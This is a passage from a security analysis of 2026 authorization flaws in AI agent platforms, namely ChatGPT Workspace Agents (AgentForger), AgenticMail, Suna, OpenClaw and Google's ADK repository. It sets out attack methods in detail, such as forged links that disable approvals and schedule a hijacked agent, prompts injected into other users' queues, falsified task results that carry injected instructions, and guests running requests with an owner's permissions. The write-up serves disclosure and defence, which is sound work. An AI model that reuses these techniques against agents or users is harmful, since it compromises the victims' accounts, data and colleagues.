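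Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security software for agents, found that a link to the builder could contain the first instruction. When a logged-in user opened the link, the page submitted the instruction immediately, without the user having to send it, and the builder carried it out under that user's account. The victim had to have access to Workspace Agents and at least one service already connected to ChatGPT. Because of that existing connection, no new consent request appeared.

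In Zenity's test, one click made the builder create an agent, attach the victim's connected services and publish it. The builder also changed Outlook's approval setting from "Always ask" to "Never ask", then started the agent in preview mode, where it acted on the victim's real accounts.

The builder also gave the agent twelve hourly schedules, staggered five minutes apart, so it ran every five minutes. Each time, it searched the victim's inbox for emails from the attacker with a certain word in the subject line, carried out the instructions in them and emailed back the results. The inbox had in effect become a task queue. The attacker submitted tasks to it, and the schedules triggered the agent to carry them out with the victim's permissions. The victim didn't need to open ChatGPT again.

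The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* reports that Zenity used this queue to make the agent list the organization's staff and projects, find a file of employees' pay, and retrieve a database password from Slack. The agent also sent the victim's colleagues a Teams message that directed them to a fake login page. Because the message came from the victim's real account, colleagues had more reason to trust it than one from an unknown address.

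Zenity calls AgentForger a form of CSRF and, according to The Decoder, a new class of attack. Web developers have long known that opening a link should not change anything on a website without the user's confirmation. AgentForger differs from older CSRF attacks in how much one forged request could do, because the builder turned a single text into an agent with its own permissions and schedule.

The usual CSRF defences might not have caught it. OpenAI's own page submitted the instruction, so the Origin header would have been correct and any secret token the page held would have been valid. The user was also authenticated and allowed to create agents. The builder lacked provenance, a record that the instruction came from a link rather than the user's keyboard.

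Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it four days later by removing the URL parameter that carried the instruction. OpenAI could instead have kept the parameter but placed its text in the prompt box for the user to send, though a user might have sent it without reading it.

Zenity disclosed AgentForger on 23 July. Its announcement, *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), said every organization using Workspace Agents was exposed before the fix, meaning only that an attack was possible. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reported that no abuse had been detected.

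Zenity also identified a second cause, which removing the parameter does not fix. The builder accepted changes to approval settings in the same conversation as other instructions, so an attacker could use the same text to request an action and turn off the approval it needed. Neither Zenity nor The Decoder mentions a change to this behaviour. If it remains, an attacker who found another way to send text to the builder could disable the approvals again. A separate confirmation for changes to approval settings, which only the user could give, would prevent that.

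## AgenticMail and Suna: access to other agents' and users' queues

AgenticMail and Suna both required a login for their task queues, but neither checked whose tasks the caller was asking for. Any agent with an AgenticMail account could read other agents' tasks and complete them with false results. Any Suna user could add a prompt to another user's queue, and the other user's agent would carry it out with that user's credentials. Two other flaws in AgenticMail let people without an account reach more powerful functions.

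### Alice completes Bob's task

AgenticMail gives AI agents real email addresses and phone numbers, and the agents can assign each other tasks. Each agent has an API key, a secret string that it sends with every request. The server checked this key to identify the calling agent before passing the request to the task functions, but those functions didn't use the agent's identity.

*PT-2026-53183 · Npm · @Agenticmail/Api* (2026), a copy of the advisory on this flaw (CVE-2026-57494) from the security company Positive Technologies, credits Yaohui Wang with finding it. Wang wrote a test in which one agent, Alice, is the intruder and another, Bob, has one pending task.

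Alice first used her own key to ask the server for Bob's pending tasks. The server sent her the task's ID and contents, which Wang had labelled as secret and intended for Bob. She then used the ID to mark the task complete and submitted her own result. The server changed the status to "completed" and stored her result.

Wang ran the test on the task functions, not a full installation, and traced the rest of the attack in the code. Alice needed Bob's name to request his tasks, but anyone with a valid key could get every agent's name from AgenticMail's directory. The functions for claiming a task, submitting a result and marking a task as failed lacked the same check that was missing from the function Wang tested.

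An attacker might not need a key, since a prompt injection in an email could make a benign agent send the same requests as Alice. The agent would need a tool that can send them, and Wang didn't test this attack.

### Task identifiers as permissions

In AgenticMail, any caller who knew a task's ID could act on that task. The server didn't check the caller against the task because it assumed that only the right agents would have the ID. The advisory calls this a capability model, and Hardy recommended the same idea for the compiler. Unlisted links to shared documents also work this way.

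Developers have good reasons to build a queue like this. The server doesn't have to keep a list of who may work on each task. An orchestrator can bring in a new helper by sending it the ID, and the helper can pass the ID on if it needs help. Each ID also opens only one task, while an agent's account might give it access to hundreds. Some servers, such as Model Context Protocol servers that can't distinguish between callers, have no alternative.

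The design works only if nobody can guess an ID and the server gives IDs only to agents that are supposed to have the permission. AgenticMail's list of pending tasks broke the second condition by giving Bob's task IDs to anyone who asked for them by his name, so longer or more random IDs would not have helped.

Both functions that Alice used have ordinary purposes. Agents need a directory to write to each other, and an orchestrator may need to check Bob's workload before assigning him more work. A developer who thinks of the ID as just a label would see no harm in including it in the list. To see the danger, the developer has to remember, as the Model Context Protocol's designers did, that other functions accept the ID as proof of permission.

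The list also contained the tasks' contents, so Alice could read Bob's work without using an ID. Removing the IDs from the list would have stopped her from changing his work but not from reading it.

NVD's *CVE-2026-57494 Detail* records that version 0.9.64 contains a fix but doesn't describe it. Wang recommended that the server show an agent's task list only to that agent, an administrator or another agent with an explicit delegated relationship. Wang also recommended that, before changing a task, the server verify that the caller is the agent doing the task, the agent that assigned it, an administrator or someone else with explicit authorization. If the developers preferred to keep using IDs as permissions, Wang recommended that they at least stop showing them to unrelated agents.

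Checking the caller is safer because task IDs are hard to keep secret, and a leaked ID is harmless if the server checks who is using it. In the capability systems Hardy had in mind, the operating system holds the capabilities and a program can't simply write one out as text. But a task ID is ordinary text, so it can end up in log files, error reports and an agent's conversation history, and a language model may repeat it in a message to another agent.

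Wang's rule could be stricter, because it would let the agent that assigned a task also write the result. An agent that wrote some code and assigned the review to Bob could then complete the review itself, approving its own code in Bob's name. A server could let the assigning agent read or cancel the task but accept a result only from Bob.

### What a false result does

Other agents rely on Bob's results. Suppose he tests new software releases, and a third agent publishes the ones that pass. The table shows how each of Alice's options could affect these agents. Wang tested only the first option and didn't study effects on other agents, so the last column is an inference from how such workflows usually operate.

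| What Alice does to Bob's task | What the server records | What the other agents may do |
|---|---|---|
| Completes it with a false result | The task is complete, with Alice's text as the result | Publish an untested release |
| Marks it as failed | The task has failed | Drop the release, or pay for the test again |
| Claims it | The task is in progress | Wait for a result that nobody is working on |

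The false result is the worst of these because nothing appears to be wrong. The publishing agent correctly waited for the test, and the test is marked complete. If a queue releases dependent tasks automatically, as Anthropic's agent teams do, the next step could start as soon as Alice sent her result.

Bob might not notice either. AgenticMail's list contained only pending and claimed tasks, so a task that Alice had marked complete would no longer appear. If Bob used the list to find his work, he would never start the test. A lock that stops two workers from claiming the same task wouldn't help, because Alice can declare the task finished without competing with Bob for it.

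A result can do further damage if a language model reads it. Alice could write "all tests passed" and add a prompt injection, such as an instruction to send the release's signing key to some address. An orchestrator that treats web pages and incoming email as untrusted may still trust a result it expects from Bob. If the agent that reads Alice's text has tools she lacks, she might also gain the use of them.

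The other agents could detect the fraud only if they knew who supplied the result. The server had that information when Alice sent her request, because she used her own key. If the server stored her name with the result, an orchestrator that checked the name could reject any result for Bob's task that didn't come from Bob.

### A score that leaves out the falsified results

GitHub gave the flaw a CVSS score of 7.1, recording a high loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity or availability. But the advisory describes how Alice replaced the result of Bob's task, which is a loss of integrity. If she claimed his tasks or marked them as failed, he couldn't do his work, which would affect availability. NVD hasn't published its own assessment.

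One possible explanation is that the scorer accepted the capability model, under which anyone who holds a task's ID is allowed to complete it. Alice then did nothing forbidden, and the only fault was that the server disclosed the ID. This reading is consistent, but it is a poor guide for operators, who need to know what an attacker can do with the whole system.

Comparing the AgenticMail flaw with the Suna flaw gives an idea of how much the omission matters. NVD's *CVE-2026-66027 Detail* (2026) gives the Suna flaw the same ratings, except for a high loss of integrity and a low loss of availability, and a score of 8.7. Both flaws' scores count as "high", but an organization that fixes the highest-scoring flaws first would get to AgenticMail later. An operator whose agents act on each other's results should treat the AgenticMail flaw as at least as urgent as the Suna one.

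### Suna: a prompt in someone else's queue

Suna is an agent platform from the company Kortix. Users work with an agent in a session, and each session has a queue of prompts waiting for the agent. A background dispatcher, which the advisory calls a drainer, takes prompts from the queue and forwards them to the running agent.

George Chen found that Suna's message queue API didn't check who owned a session or which account it belonged to. According to VulnCheck's *Suna < 0.9.102 Broken Access Control via Message Queue API*, anyone with a login could read all users' pending prompts, read or delete individual sessions, and add prompts to another user's queue.

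The attacker logs in to his own account and submits a prompt for the victim's session. The server confirms that he has a valid login and stores the prompt. The drainer then forwards it from the victim's queue to the victim's agent, which runs it with the victim's credentials and permissions. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or token, because the victim's agent already has the access he wants.

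An attacker's access depends on what the victim has connected. According to Kortix's *Changelog*, Suna sessions could by then use private GitHub repositories and Slack, and scheduled triggers could start sessions without anyone present. An attacker could have asked an agent with these connections to copy a company's source code or message its staff.

This attack is stronger than an ordinary prompt injection. Text on a web page works as an attack only if the model treats it as an instruction, and developers train models to resist that. A prompt from Suna's queue reached the agent the same way as the user's own prompts, so the model couldn't tell them apart and couldn't refuse the attacker's prompts without also refusing the user's. Better models can't be expected to solve this. The attacker could also read the prompts already waiting and then write one that fitted the work in progress.

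Version 0.9.102 fixed the flaw. The advisory attributes it to missing ownership and account isolation checks, so the fix has to compare the session's owner and account with the caller's before the server reads, deletes or adds anything. Gumloop, another agent platform, documents a queue interface that returns a 401 error if the caller has no valid key and a 403 error if the key is valid but the caller has no read access to the session. Suna's queue in effect checked only that callers were authenticated, not whether they had access to the session.

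Operators could easily have overlooked the update because Kortix's release notes for 0.9.102 don't mention a security fix. They describe a new Slack feature "plus all other pending main changes." The entry in the OSV vulnerability database, *Suna < 0.9.102 Broken Access Control via Message Queue API* (2026), connects the release to the flaw and links to the pull request (a proposed code change) that fixed it.

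Kortix also reported that until version 0.13.1, released in August 2026, Suna never checked whether a personal access token had been revoked, so revoked tokens continued to work everywhere. If that error was already present while the queue was open, people whose tokens an administrator had revoked could have used the queue too.

In late September, Kortix changed how agents identify themselves. According to Kortix's *What shipped* (2026), sessions now run under the agent's own identity, and each audit event names both the agent and the person it is working for. Investigators can now distinguish what a person did from what that person's agent did. But if someone else injected a prompt into the session, the audit events would name the victim and the victim's agent. Identifying the attacker would require a record of who submitted each prompt.

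### Where to put the ownership check

Other agent platforms have made the same mistake with sessions and workflows. *CVE-2026-30950 Allows Chat Session Hijacking In AutoGPT* (Walker, 2026) describes how any logged-in AutoGPT user could take over another user's chat session with a single request. The attacker needed only the session's ID and didn't have to belong to the victim's organization. The attacker could then read the whole conversation, and the owner lost access to it. AutoGPT fixed the flaw in version 0.6.51.

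Langflow, a tool for building agent workflows, had a flaw closer to Suna's. The security firm SecureLayer7 reports that a caller could run another user's workflow and choose its input. Workflows often contain keys for language models and cloud services, and a caller could ask the victim's agent to reveal them in its reply. The flaw scored 9.9 for severity. Exploiting it required a login, but default installations logged visitors in automatically. Version 1.9.1 fixed it.

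Langflow's code suggests a practical way to prevent such errors. Two functions let a caller run a workflow, and both used the same helper to find it by ID or name. The helper returned the workflow without checking who owned it. If the helper had also taken the caller's identity and returned only workflows open to that caller, both functions would have been safe, as would any later function that used it.

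The alternative is to add a check to each function, and it's easy to miss one. Kortix's release notes show how long it can take to cover them all. Suna 0.9.100, two releases before the queue fix, added permission checks to project functions that had none. In September 2026 Kortix closed a similar gap in its code storage, where any credential that could submit changes could also rewrite or delete any branch. A session's credential can now change only that session's branch.

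### The mail bridge

AgenticMail can connect a "bridge" inbox to Claude Code so that incoming mail wakes the agent. When a message arrived, AgenticMail's dispatcher resumed the most recent Claude Code session of the operator (the person who runs the installation). It put the sender, the subject and up to 600 characters of the message into the prompt, and it turned off Claude Code's permission prompts.

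The dispatcher checked how recent the session was and whether it was already active, but not who had sent the email. Wiz's *GHSA-fq4x-789w-jg5h*, a copy of the advisory on this flaw (CVE-2026-57495), explains that a stranger could therefore write part of a prompt for an agent with the operator's full permissions. AgenticMail required a secret from the mail relay, but this only proved that the message had come through the relay.

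AgenticMail's developers had already noted, in a code comment from an earlier security review, that the origin of incoming mail was untrusted. An agent can email the operator a question, and AgenticMail accepted an answer only if the From line matched the operator's address. If no address was configured, it rejected all answers. The Telegram version of this feature had an equivalent check. The bridge had no such check, even though it gave the sender far more power than answering a question did.

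The advisory identifies a second function with the same fault. AgenticMail could hold an outgoing email until the operator approved it by replying to a notification. It matched the reply to the held email by the notification's message ID but didn't check who had sent the reply. As with Bob's tasks, knowing an identifier was enough. A stranger would have found this ID harder to get than a list of tasks, but anyone the operator forwarded the notification to might have had it.

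An attack through the bridge could succeed only if the saved session was less than 24 hours old, the operator had routed outside mail to the bridge inbox, and the model followed the instruction in the email. The finder traced the missing check through the code and described how operators could test their own installations, but did not report a completed attack. According to Wiz, neither this flaw nor the one in the task interface is in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, which makes widespread attacks less likely but doesn't rule out isolated ones.

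The finder estimated the severity at between 7.0 and 9.0, depending on the installation. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-61739 · Npm · @Agenticmail/Claudecode+3* (2026) lists the published score as 8.2. That score is based on a high loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality, although the advisory warns that an attacker could read files and send them out. GitHub had scored the task interface flaw for disclosure but not for changes. Comparing the two flaws by their ratings would therefore give a misleading picture of both.

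NVD's *CVE-2026-57495 Detail* lists four repaired packages, including version 0.2.39 of the Claude Code package. The finder proposed that AgenticMail resume the session only for messages from the operator or the installation's own subagents, and deliver other mail without waking the agent. The finder also proposed applying the same sender check to approvals, putting clear markers around untrusted text in the prompt, and never bypassing permissions for mail from anyone but the operator.

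This type of sender check can be fooled because the sender's software fills in an email's From line. Mail providers can detect many forgeries by checking whether the sending server or a digital signature belongs to the address's domain. AgenticMail's comparison is reliable only if the message has first passed such a test. Otherwise, an attacker who knows the operator's address, which may be published on a website, can put it in the From line.

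Trusting all subagents is also risky, because a subagent that relayed an instruction from a stranger's email would still pass the check. Of the finder's proposals, restricting permission bypass would limit the damage most, because Claude Code would then ask the operator before running a dangerous command.

### The tool server's master key

AgenticMail also has a server that offers its functions as tools through the Model Context Protocol. Some of these tools are for administrators and require a master key. An operator could start the server in a mode that accepted requests over the network without requiring any credential.

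The server attached its own copy of the master key to the requests it forwarded, so the main AgenticMail program treated them as valid and carried them out. GCVE's *GHSA-63GR-G7JC-V8RG* (2026) explains that anyone who could reach the server's port could therefore use the administrators' tools without knowing the key, which makes this a simple case of a confused deputy.

The finder confirmed the flaw with a tool that only returns setup instructions. The flaw also exposed tools that delete agents, send test emails and configure the domain or relay an installation uses for mail. An attacker who changed the relay might have been able to intercept messages, including any that agents used to send each other work, though the finder didn't try this.

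OSV's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function in @agenticmail/mcp* (2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2026-50287, fixed in version 0.9.27. *CVE-2026-50287* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), rates its severity 8.7.

According to the security firm Miggo, the repaired server checks every request for a secret token before doing anything else, and rejects the request if the token is missing or wrong. By default, it also now listens only on the loopback address instead of accepting connections from any network. The token matters more than the change of address, because a web page can reach a loopback address through the developer's browser, as happened with Paperclip.

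The finder had also suggested disabling the administrative tools whenever the server ran without authentication, but Miggo doesn't mention such a restriction. It also doesn't describe separate tokens for ordinary and administrative tools. If one token gives access to both, an agent that needs the server only to send email can also delete other agents, and the operator has to guard its token as carefully as the master key. A token limited to the email tools would avoid this.

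## OpenClaw: messages run with the last sender's permissions

Until April 2026, OpenClaw could merge waiting messages from several people into one run and give that run the last sender's permissions, even though it identified the sender of each message. If the agent's owner wrote after a guest and their messages were merged, the guest's request ran with the owner's permissions. The guest didn't need a stolen password, a false name or a leaked task ID to get them.

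### Messages that arrive while the agent is busy

OpenClaw allows one active run at a time in each session, or conversation. In a run, the agent reads its input, uses its tools and replies. Each lane limits how many sessions can run in parallel. According to OpenClaw's October 2026 documentation, the main lane, which handles incoming messages, allows at least eight runs at once, and more on machines with more processors. The default in the May documentation was four.

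People often write again before the agent has finished. OpenClaw has four modes for this situation:

| Mode | What OpenClaw does with a message that arrives during a run |
|---|---|
| Steer | Adds it to the active run, where the model reads it before its next decision |
| Followup | Holds it for a separate run afterwards |
| Collect | Holds it and combines it with other waiting messages in one later run |
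| Interrupt | Stops the active run and starts a new one for the newest message |

Collect mode saves money and avoids repetition. Someone who sends a request, a correction and an afterthought in quick succession gets one answer instead of three. OpenClaw starts the combined run once the active run has ended and no new message has arrived for half a second, the default delay.

Many installations probably used collect mode by default. The documentation for openskynet, a project derived from OpenClaw, lists collect as the default for every channel. The release notes at changelogs-info list a change to steering by default in version 2026.4.29, about two weeks after the fix.

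### One run for several senders

When OpenClaw combined queued messages into one run, it took the run's authorization context from the last message in the batch. VulnCheck's *Authorization Context Reuse in Collect-Mode Queue Batches* (2026), the official record of the flaw, identifies it as CVE-2026-43535 and lists every version before 2026.4.14 as affected. It credits the researcher zsx with reporting the flaw.

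In this hypothetical example, Alice owns an agent that can read her company's customer file. Bob, a guest in the same chat, doesn't have permission to read the file. At 10:00 the agent starts a long job for Alice. At 10:01 Bob asks for the customers' phone numbers, and at 10:04 Alice asks for tomorrow's weather forecast. The job ends at 10:05, and OpenClaw starts processing the two waiting messages.

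| Version and order | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair, Bob first and Alice last | One, with Alice's permissions | The agent can read the customer file and post the numbers in the chat |
| Before the repair, Alice first and Bob last | One, with Bob's permissions | The agent can't read the file, and Alice's question also fails if it needs a tool Bob may not use |
| After the repair, either order | Two, each with its own sender's permissions | OpenClaw denies Bob's run access to the file, and Alice gets her forecast |

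In the first case, Alice approved nothing, and her message was unrelated to the customer file. Bob didn't have to time his request to the half second, because his message would wait for as long as the job lasted, and Alice could write at any point before the combined run began.

The model might still have refused Bob's request, for instance because it could see his name beside it. But a permission check is supposed to work even when the model makes the wrong decision, and this one would have approved the access.

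The second case isn't privilege escalation, since nobody gains permissions. A guest could still have disrupted the owner's requests by always writing just after the owner, so that the requests ran without the permissions they needed.

MITRE classifies the flaw as incorrect privilege assignment. GitLab's *CVE-2026-43535* (2026) adds incorrect authorization, the class for products that perform an authorization check but get it wrong. Unlike Suna's queue, which did not check who owned a session, OpenClaw performed a check but used the last sender's permissions for every message.

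### Splitting the batch

According to OSV's *GHSA-jwrq-8g5x-5fhm* (2026), OpenClaw now splits each batch of messages by the senders' authorization contexts before it starts any run, so messages with different contexts no longer share a run.

Dividing the messages this way reduces the savings intended from collect mode. If Alice writes, then Bob, then Alice again, OpenClaw needs three runs to keep both the order and the permissions right, and each run makes more calls to a paid model.

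A simpler fix would have kept the single run and given it only the permissions that all its senders shared. Bob could not have gained any permissions, but Alice's requests would have lost some whenever a guest's message landed in the same batch, whatever the order, so the nuisance in the second case would have become more common. Splitting the run avoids this, and no run combines two people's authority, which was the problem with Hardy's compiler.

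According to OpenClaw's May documentation, collect mode also ran messages for different channels or threads separately so that replies went to the right place. The page didn't cover senders' permissions, although the fix had been out for weeks. An operator who relied on it could not have known that OpenClaw now kept different senders' messages apart too, or that an older version did not.

### Why the severity scores differ

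Operators are most likely to see two CVSS 3.1 scores, VulnCheck's 6.8 (medium) and NVD's 8.1 (high). VulnCheck also published a score under version 4.0, and the project's advisory had an earlier one.

| Source | CVSS version | Score | Difficulty of the attack | Damage to confidentiality and integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project advisory, 17 April | 4.0 | 5.3 | Low | Low |
| VulnCheck, 5 May | 3.1 | 6.8 | High | High |
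| VulnCheck, 5 May | 4.0 | 7.6 | High | High |
| NVD, 7 May | 3.1 | 8.1 | Low | High |

The version 3.1 scores from VulnCheck and NVD differ only in their rating of the attack's complexity. The change history in *CVE-2026-43535* (2026), a page on the vulnerability tracker CVEFeed, shows that VulnCheck rated it as high and that NVD rated it as low two days later. VulnCheck's own two scores rest on the same view of the flaw and differ because the scoring system changed.

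Neither organization explains its rating. Under CVSS, high complexity means that an attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, and Bob can't make Alice write after him. VulnCheck describes attackers sending "multiple queued messages", which obscures this a little. All of Bob's messages have his permissions, however many he sends, so someone with more permissions has to write last.

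NVD's rating fits a busy group chat better, because the agent's owner writes to it often and Bob could ask her a question and wait for her to answer. The flaw makes no difference on an agent that only its owner can reach. Operators could therefore learn more about their risk from knowing who shares their agent's conversations than from either score.

The 5.3 rating assumes less damage. GCVE's *GHSA-jwrq-8g5x-5fhm* (2026) preserves the advisory as first published, with only this rating. Low damage is plausible if the owner's agent can do little more than a guest's, but OpenClaw agents often have access to files and a command line. In the official record, CISA rates the possible technical impact as "total". It also recorded no exploitation as of 5 May and judged that attackers couldn't easily automate the attack.

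### Permissions kept with each message

By October 2026, OpenClaw's documentation described a broader rule than the April repair. A message submitted through the Gateway, OpenClaw's central server, keeps both its sender and an upper limit on its permissions while it waits. The same limit applies if the agent hands the work to a subagent. According to OpenClaw, the queue combines messages only if their senders and tool permissions are compatible. Other messages wait in order of arrival and don't run with the permissions of the active or newest sender.

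OpenClaw also keeps Discord and Telegram messages apart in collect mode, even if they come from the same person. It accepts or rejects each of these messages separately, so if it combined them, a run could start after OpenClaw accepted one message but before it rejected another.

OpenClaw also checks permissions after a run has begun. An accepted run can continue after Bob disconnects, but if an administrator has demoted him or revoked his device, the loss of permissions applies to the run's later actions, including those of a subagent already running. According to the October documentation, a role change while a message waits could reduce the message's permissions but not raise them above the original limit.

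GitLab's *GHSA-wj55-88gf-x564* (2026), an advisory from March, describes an earlier case of this mistake in OpenClaw. OpenClaw queued actions for a node, a device connected to the Gateway, and didn't check them again on delivery, so an action that an administrator had since forbidden could still go through. The node queue relied on outdated rules, while collect mode used the wrong person's permissions. A queue that stores the sender and looks up that sender's current permissions at the start of each run avoids both errors.

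Cancelling a message needs authorization too, so a user can't clear the whole queue if it contains other people's messages. When a user stops a session, OpenClaw first cancels the waiting messages that the user is allowed to cancel, then stops the active run. If it stopped the run first, the next message could start before being cancelled.

### Steering: the first sender's permissions

Steering has the reverse problem. A new message joins a run that already has permissions, so the first sender's permissions apply. Bob benefits only if Alice starts a run before he writes.

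The May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Steering queue* stated that steering did not change the active run's tool policy or separate messages by sender. If four people wrote while the agent was using a tool, the model received all four messages together before its next decision. The page noted that each message in a shared channel already included its sender's name, so the model could identify who wrote each one.

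A name helps the model decide how much weight to give a message, but it doesn't restrict the tools. If Bob's message persuaded the model to open the customer file during Alice's run, the tool policy would have allowed it. OpenClaw repaired collect mode in mid-April, but by the end of the month it had switched the default to a mode with a similar weakness. OpenClaw's June documentation kept the same wording.

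The October documentation described a rule to close this gap. A message could join an active run only if its sender and tool permissions were compatible with that run, and otherwise had to wait. By November the rule was no longer the default, and other people's messages could again join the active run.

| Documentation | When Bob writes during Alice's run in steer mode |
|---|---|
| May and June 2026 | His message joins her run, under her run's tool policy |
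| October 2026 | His message joins only if the senders and tool permissions are compatible, and otherwise waits |
| November 2026 | His message joins by default, under her permissions, but an administrator can make it wait or have OpenClaw refuse it |

OpenClaw now presents this as a feature called collaborative steering, and there is a reasonable case for it. A team that shares an agent wants any member to be able to correct it before it finishes the wrong job, and a correction that had to wait for its own run would arrive too late. The feature also fits how OpenClaw's developers think about trust. GitLab's *GHSA-jvm4-4j77-39p6* (2026), a July advisory, restates that they regard authenticated Gateway operators as trusted unless someone crosses a separate boundary, such as an approval or an allowlist.

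The case is weaker for a channel that admits guests. Bob gets much the same influence that CVE-2026-43535 gave him, except that the operator has had a chance to read about the behavior and switch it off. In steer mode, under the November defaults, a guest's message can still take effect with the owner's permissions, though operators who updated to get the April repair might assume otherwise.

The November version of OpenClaw's *Steering queue* sets some limits. Bob can't answer or cancel a question that the agent has put to Alice. Approvals keep their own authorization, so an action that needs Alice's consent still needs it. A message from an unidentified sender can't use the run's authority. Two people can normally collaborate only within the same channel, conversation and thread.

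OpenClaw also continues to show Bob as the author of his message, but it doesn't attribute the run's later actions to individual messages. If the agent opened the customer file after both Alice and Bob had written, the record would show that it acted for Alice, and an investigator would have to infer from the conversation whose request had led the agent to open the file.

Switching collaborative steering off gives Bob a separate run, but later runs still share the conversation's history, according to the same page. The model may therefore read Bob's refused request during Alice's next run and could act on it with her permissions. This is an inference from the documented design, and such an attack would be a prompt injection that the model might well resist. To rule it out, Alice would have to keep requests that need sensitive tools in a conversation that guests can't write to.

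### A limited head start for urgent work

OpenClaw ranks work as foreground, normal or background. Foreground work has a head start of up to 15 seconds over normal work and 30 seconds over background work. Within each rank, the oldest work goes first.

If a background job joins a full lane at noon, a reply to a person can start before it if the reply joins 20 seconds later, but not if it joins 40 seconds later. Without this limit, a steady stream of replies could keep the job waiting forever, a problem called starvation. The usual remedy, ageing, raises a task's priority as it waits.

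The 30-second limit applies only to overtaking. OpenClaw never interrupts a run to make room, so the background job may wait much longer than that if long runs fill the lane. Someone who could submit many long foreground tasks within those 30 seconds could also get them all in ahead of the job. This is an inference, and the caps on parallel work would affect the length of the delay.

If each message keeps its own permissions, overtaking affects when a task runs but not what it may do. The collect-mode flaw gave the whole batch the last sender's permissions, so changing which message came last could also change what every task in the batch was allowed to do.

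### When the queue is full

By default, a session can hold 20 waiting messages. The operator chooses one of three policies for any beyond that:

| Policy | What OpenClaw discards | What reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize (default) | The oldest waiting messages | A short summary of them, as an extra prompt |
| Old | The oldest waiting messages | Nothing from the discarded messages |
| New | The message that has just arrived | The messages already waiting |

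The limit applies to the whole session, and the documentation mentions no separate limit for each sender, so one hostile sender could use up the space that everyone shares. This is an inference, because the documentation describes the limit as a way to handle bursts of messages and doesn't discuss deliberate flooding.

Suppose Alice tells a busy agent not to publish a release until she has read the notes, and her message is queued. Bob then sends 20 short messages. Under the "old" policy, OpenClaw discards Alice's instruction before the agent sees it. Under the default policy, the agent gets a summary, which might leave out her condition. The "new" policy would protect her message once it was in the queue, but Bob could fill the queue first, and OpenClaw would then reject hers.

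Bob would need a long run and a mode in which messages wait, so an agent in steer mode is less exposed. Chat services may also limit how fast he can post, and Alice would probably notice 20 strange messages in a shared channel. But a talkative guest might cause the same loss by accident.

By November OpenClaw had added some protection for group chats, where the agent may receive messages that aren't addressed to it. When the queue is full, OpenClaw discards these messages before it discards any user's request. Under the default policy it can keep a preview of each, up to 160 characters long, which it treats as untrusted background and not as a request. This wouldn't stop Bob if he addressed his messages to the agent.

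Summarizing several people's messages also merges them, so it raises the question of whose permissions apply, which OpenClaw handled incorrectly in collect mode. The May documentation described the summary as a single prompt and didn't specify whose permissions applied. The November documentation specifies that each summarized message keeps its own sender and conversation context.

### The outbound queue

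OpenClaw also queues what its agents send so that it can finish deliveries after a restart. The same researcher found a flaw in this queue, CVE-2026-43583, which affected images and other media waiting to be sent when the program stopped. The developers fixed it in the same version, 2026.4.14.

An operator can set a tool policy for a group chat, which also restricts the media that the agent may send there. To apply it, OpenClaw needs a record of the session that a file came from. According to VulnCheck's *Loss of Group Tool-Policy Context in Delivery Queue Recovery* (2026), the queue did not save this record, so after a restart OpenClaw recovered the file and sent it without the restrictions. Corgea's *Delivery queue recovery could lose group tool-policy context for media replay* reports that the fixed version now saves the session context with each entry and applies the usual policy checks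 to recovered media.

Collect mode had an authorization context for every message but used the wrong one. The outbound queue had lost the context entirely, so NVD's *CVE-2026-43583 Detail* (2026) lists that flaw as missing authorization.

This flaw was less serious because it gave an attacker no new way to read data and required a restart while a file was waiting. It affected only versions from 2026.4.10 until the fix, perhaps four days of releases if the version numbers are dates. VulnCheck scored it 5.3 under CVSS 3.1 and 6.0 under CVSS 4.0. PT Security's *PT-2026-38238* (2026) lists 6.5, again because it rates the attack as less complex. CISA had recorded no exploitation as of 7 May.

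A third OpenClaw flaw from the same weeks arose before a message joined the queue. OpenClaw can receive notifications from outside programs through hooks. Until version 2026.4.10, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-43534 Detail*, an attacker could choose a hook name that OpenClaw queued as part of a trusted system event. VulnCheck scored this flaw 9.3, higher than either of the others. Saving the context with each queue entry would not have prevented it, because the entry was already marked as trusted when OpenClaw stored it.

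## Google's ADK repository: a public agent that could trigger a privileged one

In OpenClaw's collect mode, a guest gained the owner's permissions only if the owner happened to write after him. In Google's repository for the Python version of its Agent Development Kit (ADK), which developers use to build agents, an outsider could have a trusted account submit the task for him. Dan Lisichkin's *I'll Just Call You* (2026) described how text from a stranger could make one agent post a comment that started a second agent, which only maintainers were supposed to start. Lisichkin works for Pillar Security, which sells security software for AI.

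### Comments that start agents

Outsiders contribute to a public GitHub project by opening an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request. A project can also have workflows, which are files listing the steps GitHub runs after a certain event. According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, such events include a new issue, a new comment and an added label. GitHub passes the event's details to the workflow and runs the steps on a temporary machine called a runner.

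If one of those steps starts an agent, a comment works as a task submission. The comment's author is the submitter, GitHub is the dispatcher, and the agent on the runner is the worker. Flutter, another Google project, has a workflow file called *Gemini Dispatch* that starts an agent when a comment begins with a trigger word. The rest of the comment becomes part of the agent's instructions. The workflow acts only on comments from ordinary user accounts whose holders are owners, members or collaborators of the project. GitHub supplies the author's role, so an outsider can't claim one in the comment text.

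GitHub also limits how workflows can start each other. Each job receives a built-in token, and a comment posted with that token doesn't start another workflow. Some pull requests opened with the token do start workflows, but those runs wait until someone with write access approves them. Neither limit applies to a personal access token, a long-lived credential tied to a user's account. GitHub says the rule is meant to prevent accidental loops, and it recommends a personal access token to developers who want one workflow to start another.

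### Public agents with a collaborator's account

The ADK maintainers used agents to sort incoming issues and pull requests. These agents posted comments using the personal access token of "adk-bot", an ordinary user account with the role of collaborator. Their comments could therefore start workflows, and GitHub labelled them as coming from a collaborator.

Lisichkin found two routes from a public agent to a restricted one:

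| | Pull-request route | Issue route |
|---|---|---|
| Public agent | Labels and comments on new pull requests | Analyses new issues |
| Restricted agent | Reviews code or follows a maintainer's request | Writes a fix and opens a pull request |
| What an attacker could take from the restricted agent's runner | A temporary token that can edit issues, comments and reviews | adk-bot's own token, a Google API key and a Google Cloud key |

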